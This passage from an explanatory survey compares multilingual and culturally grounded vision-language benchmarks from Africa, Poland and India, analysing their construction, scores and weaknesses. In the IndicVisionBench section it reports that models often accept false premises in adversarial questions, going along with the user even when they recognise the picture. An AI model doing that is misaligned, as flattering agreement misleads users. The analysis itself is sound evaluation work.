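In English, LLaVA scored 58.9% on people and everyday life, 45.4% on food and 44.5% on pop culture. In the local languages, food was its worst category, at 31.9%. Romero and colleagues suggest that ordinary image collections contain plenty of everyday human activity, while dishes and celebrities differ from place to place. Some questions about people also need little local knowledge, such as one in the paper about the colour of a T-shirt.

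If models had memorised pictures from the web, they should do worse on the annotators' own photographs. LLaVA scored lower on them, but only by 0.9 points in English and 3.2 in the local languages, and mBLIP-BLOOMZ scored slightly higher on them in both. The two groups of pictures also differ in subject, with food having the most personal photographs and pop culture the fewest, so the small differences in score don't show whether the models had seen the web images before.

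### Newer scores on CVQA

Recent papers have mostly tested small and medium-sized open models on CVQA. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.2% for Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025. That is lower than GPT-4o's score from 2024, and it is a single average, so it doesn't show any gap between languages.

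Cahyawijaya and colleagues then tried to improve Gemma's knowledge of Southeast Asia by training a copy of the model on pictures and text from the region. The retrained copy was much worse, scoring 35.6% on CVQA, but a blend of 10% of its weights with 90% of the original's scored 68.8%. The blended model gained 1.7 points over the original on CVQA's Southeast Asian questions, almost the same as its 1.6-point gain on the whole test. On SEA-VQA, another test of the region's culture, the score rose from 41.0% to 61.7%. Either the training covered SEA-VQA's topics and formats better than CVQA's, or CVQA is poor at detecting this kind of regional learning.

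*Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found something similar with smaller models. VLMs built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B scored between 47.8% and 49.0% on CVQA, whether their image training was in English, in several languages or a mixture. The same multilingual training usually added 2 to 3 points on MTVQA, which tests reading text in pictures. Multilingual training doesn't by itself teach a model to recognize local things such as dishes.

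*M4-RAG* (2025), which tests VLMs that receive helpful documents along with the question, provides the best recent evidence on CVQA's language gap. Switching the prompt from English to the local language mostly lowered scores by 1 to 2% in languages with plenty of training data, and by more in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or image-text data. The language of the documents mattered much more. Supplying the relevant background in the local language instead of English lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score on CVQA's low-resource languages by as much as 32.4%. A model may handle a one-line question in Igbo or Sinhala but be unable to use a page of text in that language.

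### Afri-MCQA

CVQA includes only five African languages. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) covers 15, from 12 countries, with 7,500 questions, or about 500 per language. The languages range from Hausa and Amharic, with tens of millions of speakers, to Kikuyu, with about 8 million.

Tonja and colleagues followed CVQA's rules and categories but hired their writers through Upwork, a website for freelancers. The writers had to live in a country where people speak the language. Each writer first submitted 50 questions, and only writers whose work was good enough after feedback wrote the other 450. An experienced native speaker of each language then reviewed all the questions in that language. This process is stricter than CVQA's, and the larger question sets reduce the margin of error for a single language from about 6 points to about 4.

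The writers also read their questions and answers aloud in their own language and, for 13 of the 15 languages, in English. Many African languages are mainly spoken, and their speakers often learn to read in a colonial language. A typed question in Luganda may therefore be a less realistic test than a spoken one.

The first three columns of scores below are for multiple-choice questions in text. The last two are from text-only control tests that require little African cultural knowledge. AfriMMLU tests general knowledge, and AfriXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

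| Model | Afri-MCQA, English | Afri-MCQA, African languages | Drop | Drop on AfriMMLU | Drop on AfriXNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 2.4 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 13.7 | 24.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 18.5 | 37.7 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7% | 31.0% | 19.7 | 31.1 | 29.0 |

Tonja and colleagues conclude that understanding the language is the main problem, because scores drop more on the control tests than on Afri-MCQA. This comparison is weak evidence for the Qwen models. Qwen 7B fell to 31.3% on Afri-MCQA, where guessing gives 25%, and to 34.3% on AfriXNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Both scores are close to guessing, so the drop on AfriXNLI is larger mainly because the model scored 81.1% there in English.

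Language and cultural knowledge both seem to matter, and the English scores are better evidence of missing knowledge. Qwen 7B scored 73.8% on AfriMMLU in English but only 49.8% on Afri-MCQA in English, so it missed about half the cultural questions even in a language it handles well. The two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but Tonja and colleagues also found that a model's results across languages on Afri-MCQA were only weakly related to its results on the control tests.

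Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, lost 10.5 points on general knowledge but only 2.4 on African culture. It clearly has some trouble with the languages, but this hardly affects its answers about the culture. The local-language version of a question may be easier to match with the model's training data, since it uses the local name for the dish or garment in the picture.

When Tonja and colleagues removed the answer options, Gemini's English score fell from about 78% to 38%, and the smaller models scored between 9% and 24%. Guessing explains only part of Gemini's drop. A model that could answer 38% of the questions without options and picked at random on the rest would score about 54% with four options, so Gemini often chose the right option for questions it couldn't otherwise answer. Some of the smaller models scored close to zero on free-text questions in African languages. GPT-4o-mini judged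 these answers, and native speakers also checked a sample of 50 in each of eight languages. By their count, Gemini did better in the African languages than in English.

Gemini's scores barely changed when the questions were spoken. The Qwen models lost only 1 to 2 points on multiple choice, but the small models scored 2 to 5% on free-text questions in spoken African languages. When asked which of the 15 languages a recording was in, the Qwen models were right 2 to 4% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random. They couldn't have understood the questions, and multiple-choice scores alone would not have shown this.

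### The language gap in current models

None of the CVQA and Afri-MCQA scores above is for a 2026 frontier model. The closest evidence for those models comes from newer tests with questions written by native speakers.

Kołos and colleagues tested several 2026 models on their Polish benchmark. The best, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B in its reasoning mode, scored 71.5%, ahead of GPT-5.4 (65.9%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (65.6%). The researchers also used a language model to translate a sample of 465 questions into English and German, then corrected the translations by hand. Qwen3.5-397B scored about 7 points lower in both languages than in Polish. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 31B also did worse, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 8.3 points in English. Unlike the other strong models, GPT-5.4 did better in English.

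Most of the strong models therefore do better in Polish than in English, the reverse of the usual gap, but the test exaggerates the difference. About a quarter of the sampled questions are about the Polish language itself, including its grammar, idioms and dialects, and such questions lose meaning in any translation. The models also had to write free-text answers in Polish even when the question was in English.

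Tests of language models show the same pattern. In *CulturALL* (2026), which covers 14 languages, accuracy was 36.4% on English translations of the prompts, about 8 points lower than on the originals. But *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that on questions with no cultural content, models did better in English than in any of 13 other languages, including French and Chinese. Models seem to be generally more capable in English but to retrieve some cultural knowledge more easily in the local language. As a model's general ability in a local language improves, that language's advantage on cultural knowledge can cancel or outweigh the general advantage of English.

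Language gaps remain. *MInfoVisQA* (November 2026) tests 25 models on information-dense images, with both the questions and the text in the images translated. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall accuracy, at 81.9%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% when the image, question and answer were in the same language, but the difference between their best and worst languages was 7.8 points for Gemini and 20.3 for Kimi. In Telugu, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%, so the two averages wouldn't help someone choose a model for Telugu speakers.

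All 25 models also did worse on English questions when the text in the image was in another language. The loss was about 1.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 13.0 for Qwen3.5-397B, which did so well in Polish. These images don't test cultural knowledge, and some of the loss may come from the translations or from how the researchers inserted them into the images.

Models can score far lower in languages with very little training data than in English. On the parallel questions in *Global PIQA* (2025), a text-only test of common sense, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. GPT-5.4 scored 28% in Ekpeye. Neither CVQA nor Afri-MCQA includes Ekpeye, so the small gaps they found for the best models apply only to the languages they cover.

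Models' cultural knowledge is still improving quickly. *PUMA* (2026), another Polish test, gives each model two scores. Taking the lower score for each, Claude Opus 4.7 got 61.7 and the newer Claude Fable 5, from the same company and year, got 78.0. Scores on local knowledge can therefore go out of date within a year. Because *PUMA* is only in Polish, it can't measure a gap between languages.

### ALM-Bench

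Writing questions by hand limits how many languages a benchmark can cover. ALM-Bench covers about 100 by having a language model write most of the questions and people correct them. Tonja and colleagues criticise its heavy reliance on machine-written questions and web images. Most of its questions aren't native-written by CVQA's standard, even where a native speaker has approved the final wording. Unlike CVQA, it includes true/false and free-text questions.

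The scores that Viveiros and colleagues published in October 2025 show little or no gap between English and other languages for the better open models. Gemma 3 12B and TowerVision-9B scored 1.0 and 1.6 points higher on the multilingual part than in English. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 81.0% in English and 76.2% on the multilingual part. Because the pictures come from different cultures, the questions aren't parallel across languages, and a model can do better outside English because those questions are easier. The scores also cover few of the low-resource languages that make ALM-Bench unusual.

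Machine-written questions may also be easier for a model to answer than questions written by people. The model that writes them can only generate questions about things in its training data or in the picture. People who correct the finished questions will notice a wrong name for a festival, but they may not think to replace the question with one about what their family does that day.

### Exams as benchmarks

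Exams offer native text without the cost of hiring writers. M3Exam, from 2023, was an early multilingual exam benchmark with images. According to Salazar and colleagues, it has 12,317 multiple-choice questions in nine languages, but only about 23% require an image. Their own benchmark, Kaleidoscope, has 20,911 questions, and 55% require an image.

Contributors from 20 countries collected the exams for Kaleidoscope. Software extracted the text and images, language models helped put them in order, and people checked that each image matched the right question. Two people had to approve each exam before it was added. If every model failed a question, the researchers looked for a missing image or a wrong answer key, and reviewed the whole exam if they found one.

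In the published results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 62.9%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-4o with 58.3%. All three did much better on text-only questions than on those with images; Claude scored 73.5% on the former and 55.6% on the latter. GPT-4o came third partly because it gave no valid choice on 10.5% of the image questions, including some medical ones it refused to answer. When only valid answers are counted, it scored 62.1% overall, close to the other two.

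The best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 52.9%, and Pangea-7B scored 31.3%. Salazar and colleagues asked the closed models to reason step by step, with instructions in the language of the exam, but asked the open models for an immediate answer, with instructions in English. They chose immediate answers because step-by-step reasoning had not helped the smaller open models in early trials. The different prompts may explain part of the gap between the closed models and the largest open one.

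Kaleidoscope's language scores also depend on which exams the contributors could find. Eight of the 18 languages have exams in only one subject. The models did best in Lithuanian, probably because its exams are mostly in the humanities and social sciences, even though it has far less training data than English, Spanish or German. On questions with images, Claude scored 93.4% in sociology and 44.4% in mathematics. The models struggled in Telugu and Nepali, where every question needs an image. The overall score gives each language equal weight, so Nepali's 126 questions count as much as Portuguese's 2,000.

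Kaleidoscope is far from everyday life, most clearly in its images. Only 631 of its image questions, about 5.5%, use a photograph, while more than 8,000 use a figure or diagram. History, geography and driving-licence questions can require local knowledge, but a model that does well on Kaleidoscope has mainly shown that it can read technical drawings and solve school problems in the language of the exam. Kołos and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier Polish benchmark that consists of national exams. Kaleidoscope's weak mathematics scores are out of date, because models have improved greatly at mathematics since 2024.

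Exams seldom provide parallel items, but some countries set the same exam in more than one language. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) uses questions in English and Hindi from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. On the 2025 exam, GPT-5 answered 7.0% of the questions correctly only in English and 3.6% only in Hindi, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 6.9% correctly only in English and 10.6% only in Hindi. Examiners checked both versions for real candidates, so this is a cleaner measure of a language gap than a machine-translated exam, though it doesn't measure anything about Indian culture.

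### What each method provides and costs

| Method | Benchmarks | Main advantages | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native writing | CVQA, Afri-MCQA | Local topics, natural wording, new photographs, parallel English version | Slow; 200 to 500 questions per language; difficulty depends on the writers |
| Machine writing, human correction | ALM-Bench | About 100 languages | Topics that a model thinks of; mostly web images |
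| Existing exams | Kaleidoscope, M3Exam | Expert questions; up to 2,000 per language | Mostly school subjects; different exams in each language; public sources |

Developers train models on text from the web, which may include past exam papers and answers from these public sources. CVQA's personal photographs were new when Romero and colleagues collected them, but the researchers have since published the dataset, so later models are more likely to have been trained on it.

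Of these methods, only native writing starts from what a local person considers worth asking, and it is the best choice for testing whether a model knows a place. The English versions of the questions also help to partly separate a model's trouble with the language from its lack of local knowledge, as the Afri-MCQA results show. Native writing is no better than the alternatives for comparing countries, because CVQA's writers in Spain and Uruguay never had to agree on what counts as a hard question, and neither did the examiners in Lithuania and Nepal.

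## How do the Indian-language suites work, and what have they found?

India has 22 official languages, 28 states and eight union territories, and the broad benchmarks cover only a small part of this diversity. PangeaBench, for example, has no native-written Hindi questions about Indian pictures. In 2025, Indian companies and universities began to publish India-only suites that cover most or all of the country's regions. In the largest of these, language models drafted or translated most of the questions, and people checked at least some of the results. These suites have far more questions than CVQA's few hundred per language, but most of their Indian-language text is translated from English.

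### How IndicVisionBench is built

*IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) uses India's states and union territories as a proxy for culture. It has separate tracks for answering questions, reading scanned pages and translating captions. Most of the team worked at Krutrim, an AI company in Bangalore, and they presented the benchmark in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The question track has 4,117 pictures. Volunteers, including some of the researchers, took 615 of them. Cultural experts found the other 3,502, all openly licensed, by searching Google for a topic and a state, such as "Music in Nagaland".

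The 13 topics range from food and festivals to sports and the economy. Heritage, religion and architecture make up just over a third of the questions, while customs such as greetings make up 4.3%. The experts aimed for about 100 pictures per region, whatever its population. Lakshadweep, a group of islands with roughly 65,000 people, has 101 pictures, and Uttar Pradesh, with more than 200 million, has 129. Karnataka has the most, 242, perhaps because many of the volunteers lived in its capital, Bangalore. The most populous states get so little weight that the overall average is a poor measure of how well a model would serve a typical Indian user.

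Annotators described each picture in a few keywords, and a VLM expanded these into a detailed English caption. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash then drafted six questions per picture. Two are short-answer, one is long-answer, one is multiple-choice with four options, one is true/false, and one is an "adversarial" question that contains a false assumption. People corrected the drafts. For some pictures, Gemini also translated the questions into the region's main language, and people corrected the translations too.

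The benchmark's advertised size is "37K+" questions. It consists of three parts, with six questions per picture in each language.

| Part | Pictures | Languages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,011 | English | 24,066 |
| Regional | 1,007 of the same pictures | One of ten Indian languages for each picture | 6,042 |
| Parallel | 106 others | English and all ten Indian languages | 6,996 |
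| **Total** | | | **37,104** |

The paper gives a total of 37,740 questions, apparently because it counts the 636 English questions in the parallel part twice. Together with the English part, those 636 bring the number of English questions to 24,702, about two-thirds of the benchmark. The remaining 12,402 are all translations of English questions in the benchmark.

The number of pictures per language in the regional part is also uneven. In the slides Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2026) presented on *IndicVisionBench*, Hindi has 448 pictures, Odia 38 and Punjabi 31. So one more correct answer raises a model's score on the four-option questions by 0.2 percentage points in Hindi and 3.2 in Punjabi.

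### IndicVisionBench results by model and language

Faraz and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. Software marks the four-option and true/false answers, which must match the key exactly. GPT-4o grades the other answers from 0 to 10. It is also one of the models tested, so it grades its own answers, as it does on xChatBench. The scores below are for the English part and include only the first of the two short-answer questions.

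| Model | Four options | True/false | Short answer | Long answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 95% | 8.58 | 9.30 | 5.79 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 91% | 8.19 | 8.75 | 2.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% | 92% | 7.98 | 8.55 | 2.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87% | 88% | 7.68 | 8.56 | 1.50 |
| Pangea-7B | 85% | 37% | 6.72 | 7.01 | 0.67 |
| Chitrarth-1 | 81% | 68% | 6.22 | 7.53 | 0.03 |
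| PALO | 72% | 43% | 5.51 | 7.12 | 0.19 |
| Maya | 69% | 71% | 5.00 | 6.98 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on every type of question, though it was also used to help write the questions. The stronger models score similarly on the four-option questions. Pangea-7B trails GPT-4o by only 5 points on these, but by much more when it has to write out an answer.

Pangea's true/false score of 37% is below the 50% expected from guessing. On the parallel questions, it scored 47% in English, 85% in Hindi and 79% in Telugu. A model that can judge a statement in Hindi can presumably judge it in English, so Pangea may have given its English answers in a form that the exact-match rule rejected. Gemma 3 has a similar problem in other languages. It scored 93% on true/false questions in Malayalam but only 43% in Odia, where it still answered 83% of the four-option questions correctly. The true/false scores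 are therefore a poor measure of a language gap.

Scores on the short answers in the parallel part are a better measure because every language has the same 106 pictures and questions. Scores are out of 10.

| Model | English | Mean of ten Indian languages | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.22 | 7.93 | 7.57 (Kannada) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.39 | 6.84 | 6.28 (Odia) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.98 | 6.65 | 5.94 (Odia) |
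| GPT-4o | 7.59 | 6.07 | 4.85 (Odia) |
| Chitrarth-1 | 5.95 | 5.45 | 4.68 (Malayalam) |

Gemini's score fell only 0.3 points outside English, but GPT-4o's fell 1.5. GPT-4o ranked second in English and fourth in the Indian languages, so the English ranking would mislead someone choosing a model for Kannada or Odia speakers. Chitrarth-1, a 7-billion-parameter model that Krutrim built for ten Indian languages, scored about half a point lower outside English. Pangea-7B scored slightly higher than Chitrarth-1 in English, at 6.17, but only 4.09 in Telugu and 3.07 in Tamil.

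The regional part ranks the languages differently because each language has its own images. Kannada was Gemini's lowest-scoring language on the parallel short answers, at 7.57, but its highest-scoring on the regional ones, at 8.73. Kannada can't be both Gemini's best and worst Indian language, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

Faraz and colleagues also found no clear pattern of models doing better when the language of the question matches the region in the picture, for example when a Tamil question is about Tamil Nadu. Across models, English questions gave the best results, followed by Hindi and Bengali. In the Polish results, by contrast, most strong models did better in the local language. One reason may be that native speakers wrote the Polish questions, while the Indian ones are translations. A Tamil speaker writing about a temple festival might have used local words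 that a translation from English leaves out.

The paper also reports that the models did badly on pictures from Odisha, the state where most Odia speakers live, whatever the language of the question. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because comparing every region in every language requires the parallel questions, which cover only 106 pictures from 36 regions. With about three pictures per region, a few obscure ones could make any state look difficult.

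The evidence on Odia is better because it comes from all 106 pictures. Three of the five models in the table scored lowest in Odia. But Gemini answered 97% of the four-option questions correctly in Odia, its best result in any language. It seems to understand the Odia questions well, though its written answers score slightly lower in Odia than in most other languages.

### Questions with a false assumption

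An adversarial question states something false about the picture as if it were a fact, and the model has to correct it. One asks how "this Bikaneri folk painting" was made, but the picture shows Aipan, a ritual art from Kumaon in the Himalayas. Another asks for the main ingredients of a tandoori chicken dish, but the picture shows paneer tikka, which is made with cheese. The guidelines rule out tentative questions such as "Is this a Bikaneri art piece?", which would prompt the model to check.

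These were by far the hardest questions. The four smaller models almost never corrected the mistake. Chitrarth-1 scored 0.03 on these questions, compared with 7.53 on long answers.

A model can fail an adversarial question because it doesn't recognise the dish, or because it recognises the dish but goes along with the user. The second kind of failure seems to be common. GPT-4o scored 8.19 on short answers about the pictures in the English part but only 2.95 on adversarial questions about the same pictures, many of which it probably recognised. The adversarial score therefore partly measures how willing a model is to contradict the user, which has little to do with India. Adversarial questions about non-Indian dishes, such as pizza, would help to separate the two causes.

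Comparing Gemini's scores on the adversarial questions in English (5.79) and Telugu (2.73) is misleading because they come from different sets of pictures. The English score is based on 4,011 pictures from all over India, and the Telugu score on a small regional set. The parallel questions give a fairer comparison.

| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash, different pictures | Gemini 2.5 Flash, same 106 pictures |
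|---|---|---|
| English | 5.79 | 6.14 |
| Hindi | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 5.02 |
| Gujarati | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| Punjabi | 5.71 | 4.66 |
| Odia | 3.92 | 4.09 |

When the languages are compared on the same pictures, the gap between English and Telugu shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.1, and Telugu rises from the lowest score of the ten Indian languages to the second highest, after Hindi. A language gap remains, since Gemini averaged 4.8 in the Indian languages and 6.1 in English. Gemini was less likely to correct a user who wrote in an Indian language, even though its short answers in those languages were almost as good as in English.

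The ranking of the models also depends on the pictures. GPT-4o scored 2.95 in English on the main set but 1.10 on the parallel set, a drop too large to be sampling error. On the parallel set, Gemma 3 beat GPT-4o in English and in all ten Indian languages.

In their 2026 slides, Faraz and colleagues report statistical tests in which Gemini beat GPT-4o and Gemma 3 across all languages and question types, with one exception in Punjabi. But GPT-4o averaged slightly higher than Gemini, 3.10 to 2.94, on the Gujarati adversarial questions about regional pictures. Gemini clearly leads these two models overall, but the regional sets are too small to support a firm ranking in every language.

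### Reading pages and translating captions

For the text-recognition track, Faraz and colleagues took 876 scanned pages from Wikisource, a free online library. They used only pages whose text had been fully checked by volunteers. The model has to copy out the page exactly.

Lower scores are better in Faraz and colleagues' table, even though they call the measure a similarity score. It works like a normalised edit distance, roughly the share of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to get the correct text. A perfect copy scores 0, and a score near 100 means that almost nothing is right.

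| Language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chitrapathak | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.1 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 63.4 |
| Bengali | 11.3 | 17.1 | 31.5 | 55.5 |
| Punjabi | 14.6 | 17.7 | 29.8 | 68.9 |
| Tamil | 15.3 | 19.3 | 31.4 | 74.4 |
| Hindi | 16.0 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 54.6 |
| Kannada | 17.2 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 94.3 |
| Gujarati | 24.1 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 90.5 |
| Telugu | 33.3 | 38.8 | 57.1 | 96.0 |
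| Odia | 41.7 | 50.7 | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| Malayalam | 59.6 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 94.7 |

Gemini made the fewest errors in every language. Chitrapathak, a closed model made for Indian-language documents, was second in all but Gujarati. Pangea-7B had an error score of 99.5 in Hindi, so it could barely read the pages.

GPT-4o's results show how different this skill is from understanding typed text. It answered 83% of the four-option questions correctly in Kannada but scored 94.3 on the Kannada pages, which means it got almost every word wrong. A user could discuss a photograph sensibly with GPT-4o in Kannada and then get nonsense from it about a printed page. However, the pages are hard and include some handwriting, so a shop sign or a modern form might be easier.

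Word error scores also exaggerate some failures, because a single wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong. In Telugu, Gemini's error score was 33.3 for words but 7.2 for characters, so most of its wrong words were nearly right. In Malayalam, its character error score was 30.6, a much more serious problem.

A few extreme outputs can distort other measures, such as word error rate. This standard measure of text recognition has no upper limit, because a model can add any number of extra words. Llama 4 sometimes repeated the same text until it reached its maximum output length. Its average word error rate in Malayalam was about 25 (2,500%), though its median was 0.87 (87%). Faraz and colleagues therefore prefer a measure capped at 100.

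The translation track uses the 106 parallel pictures. Each has a long English caption, which the model translates into ten languages using both the caption and the picture. Gemini again came first in every language. Its BLEU scores against human-checked translations ranged from 53.3 in Gujarati to 28.7 in Malayalam. Malayalam often uses one long word where Hindi uses several, so exact matches are rarer, and the lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse translation.

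Chitranuvad is a version of Chitrarth trained further to translate captions into Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam, but its BLEU scores were no higher than Chitrarth-1's in any of those languages. The extra training also seems to have severely harmed its performance in Odia and Punjabi, which weren't included. Chitranuvad scored 0.9 in Odia, compared with 11.1 for Chitrarth-1, and 1.6 in Punjabi, compared with 10.4.

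Faraz and colleagues haven't tested whether the picture helps with translation, and they note that earlier studies found it made little difference. This track may therefore mostly test text translation.

### How DRISHTIKON is built

*DRISHTIKON* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) covers more languages than IndicVisionBench but uses only four-option questions. It has questions about all 36 Indian states and union territories in English and 14 Indian languages, including Assamese, Urdu, Konkani and Sindhi, which IndicVisionBench lacks.

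Annotators with a background in history, sociology or cultural studies wrote 2,126 questions in English. They drew on Wikipedia, travel and culture websites, and the *Times of India*, and paired each question with a picture from Google Image Search. The wrong options typically include one that is close to the answer, such as a dish from the same state, and one that reflects a common mistake. A second annotator checked every question, and a cultural expert settled difficult cases. Disagreements came mostly from traditions that neighbouring states share, which shows a weakness of using states as a proxy.

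Maji and colleagues then chose 720 of the questions, 20 from each region, and used prompts to turn each into three new versions meant to need more reasoning. The "common-sense" version describes the subject indirectly, the "multi-hop" version requires at least two linked facts, and the "analogy" version compares the subject with something else. One analogy question is which painted vehicle is to Tamil Nadu's temple processions what the red double-decker bus is to London. The answer is the temple chariot.

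The new questions often give the model more information than the old ones. One multi-hop example asks what object, made of cloth, neem leaves and a copper vessel, people hang outside their homes, and mentions that the community celebrates Gudi Padwa. The model hardly needs the picture to answer *gudi*, because the festival's name contains the word.

Google's Gemini Pro translated all the questions into the 14 other languages. In IndicVisionBench, people corrected the translations throughout, but in this benchmark bilingual reviewers checked only samples. The 2,126 original questions and 2,160 new ones make 4,286, which in 15 languages comes to 64,290 items, two more than the benchmark's published total of 64,288. Since the new questions reuse the subjects of the old ones, these items test at most 2,126 separate pieces of cultural knowledge. The translations are useful for comparing languages,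 but they don't widen the benchmark's coverage of Indian culture.

### DRISHTIKON results

Maji and colleagues tested 13 models, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did best across languages and question types.

Models did best in English, where many came close to the maximum score, followed by Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. They did worst in Sindhi, Konkani and Kannada, where accuracy was in some cases more than 40% lower than in English. Each language has the same questions about the same pictures, so the pictures can't explain this gap, but unchecked translation errors could explain part of it.

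Models did better on Kerala, Gujarat and West Bengal than on Lakshadweep, Mizoram, and Dadra and Nagar Haveli. Maji and colleagues suggest that the better-known states appear more often in training data. Their examples of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes fit this explanation. Shown a picture of a tribal uprising, the model named the leaders of the Santhal rebellion instead of Budhu Bhagat, who led the less famous Kol rebellion. It placed a martial dance from Jharkhand in neighbouring Odisha, which has a similar one, and Paitkar scroll painting, also from Jharkhand, in Gujarat.

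A fourth example may be a bad question. The picture shows the sign of the National Gallery of Modern Art, and the question is which city it is in. The model answered Mumbai, but the answer key lists Delhi. The gallery has branches in both cities, and the sign alone may not show which one it is.

Models did best on the original questions and the common-sense versions, and their accuracy fell sharply on the multi-hop ones. Results were most uneven on analogies. Scores on these two harder types rose by up to 10 to 15% when the prompt told the model to examine the picture, recall relevant traditions, combine the two and consider the region. Maji and colleagues call this chain-of-thought prompting, which normally means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but their prompt told the model to give only the final option. Most of the models therefore had no space in which to reason,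 so their gain must have come from the instructions themselves.

The most surprising result is that SmolVLM-256M often beat much larger models, including Janus-Pro-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. SmolVLM-256M has 256 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), about one-hundredth as many as Gemma 3 27B. Maji and colleagues conclude that good training can matter more than size.

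That is true in general, but it's a doubtful explanation here. A model this small has little room for facts about 36 regions, let alone in 15 languages. DRISHTIKON also ranks Maya among the strongest models and Chitrarth-1 among the weakest, but on IndicVisionBench's parallel four-option questions, Chitrarth-1 beat Maya by 79% to 58% in Hindi and by 73% to 46% in Bengali. Both tests use multiple-choice questions about Indian culture, so knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

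One possible cause is the way the researchers' software extracted each model's choice. A small model that always replies with a single letter gets about a quarter of the answers right by luck, while a better model that writes a sentence in Konkani may get no credit for a correct answer. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model designed to reason at length before answering, also did badly, which is consistent with this explanation. Shuffling the options and counting the invalid replies would help test it. Without those checks, SmolVLM's result is weak evidence that tiny models know Indian culture.

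### Smaller and text-only suites

Krutrim AI's *BharatBench* (2025) came before IndicVisionBench and includes text, speech and images. Its image set is small, with 30 images for each of nine languages, including English, and five prompts per image, but it was made with more local input. Annotators and linguists chose the images from about 1,000 per language on national and regional newspaper websites, and language experts wrote the questions and answers. News images are more likely to show recent events and ordinary life than images found by searching for a state's "heritage".

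The published results make little use of this. They cover only captioning and compare two models, Krutrim's own Chitrarth and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B. Chitrarth scored higher in seven languages, tied in Hindi and lost in Malayalam. With 30 pictures per language and a lead of only 0.01 in English, some of these wins could easily be chance.

*BharatBench* also includes machine translations of four English tests. One is POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the picture. Chitrarth and Llama both scored 88 in English. In Telugu, Chitrarth scored 71 and Llama 55, but Llama led 75 to 68 in Hindi. In Sanskrit, both scored below 50 on these yes-or-no questions. Because the questions are the same in every language, the drops aren't evidence that the models lack knowledge about India.

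*HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) covers only Hindi and Telugu but has about 4,000 questions in each. It combines translated English tests with two new Indian sets with matching English versions, so researchers can measure the language gap separately on Indian and non-Indian material, much as Peinl and Tischler did for German. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* makes a similar comparison for science questions across six Indian languages, but uses only translations.

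*VIRAASAT* (Surana, Maji and colleagues, 2026) tests knowledge of Indian culture without images, so it is not a VLM benchmark, but it is useful here because it is meant to test more than the ability to name things. Thirteen students from different states collected more than 700 cultural items, such as dishes, sarees and festivals, and linked each to its state. Software then joined pairs of items from the same state to make 3,218 questions, each designed to require two steps of reasoning. For example, one question asks which sacred riverside steps on the Ganges are in the state that celebrates the Ramman festival. The festival belongs to Uttarakhand, so the answer is Har ki Pauri. Without the festival clue, the steps at Varanasi in Uttar Pradesh would also fit.

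One question that doesn't work this way asks which fermented sweet of milk and sugar or jaggery comes from the state where people wear the Garad saree. Anyone who knows *mishti doi*, a sweet yoghurt from West Bengal, can answer it without knowing anything about sarees. Reviewers were supposed to correct clues that gave the answer away, but this question is among the paper's examples. Adding a picture of the saree would make the question visual but wouldn't fix the flaw.

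Surana and colleagues also trained models on worked examples in which each step looks up an item or a state. These models did up to 20% better than models trained on ordinary written reasoning. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, since the training and test questions use the same collection of items and templates.

### Sarvam's test and newer models

The published IndicVisionBench and DRISHTIKON results cover models from 2025 or earlier. Newer scores for reading text come from Sarvam AI, a company in Bangalore. Its February 2026 announcement, *Sarvam Vision*, introduces a small VLM for documents and a benchmark of 20,267 text samples. The samples come from pages printed or written since 1800 and cover all 22 official languages. The score is word accuracy, which is 100 minus the word error rate as a percentage, so this time higher is better.

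| Language | Sarvam Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.9 | 95.1 | 93.1 | 84.9 |
| Malayalam | 91.6 | 87.1 | 82.9 | 56.7 |
| Telugu | 87.7 | 85.3 | 71.3 | 35.7 |
| Odia | 82.0 | 75.4 | 57.2 | 10.5 |
| Maithili | 82.0 | 51.0 | 26.1 | 13.7 |
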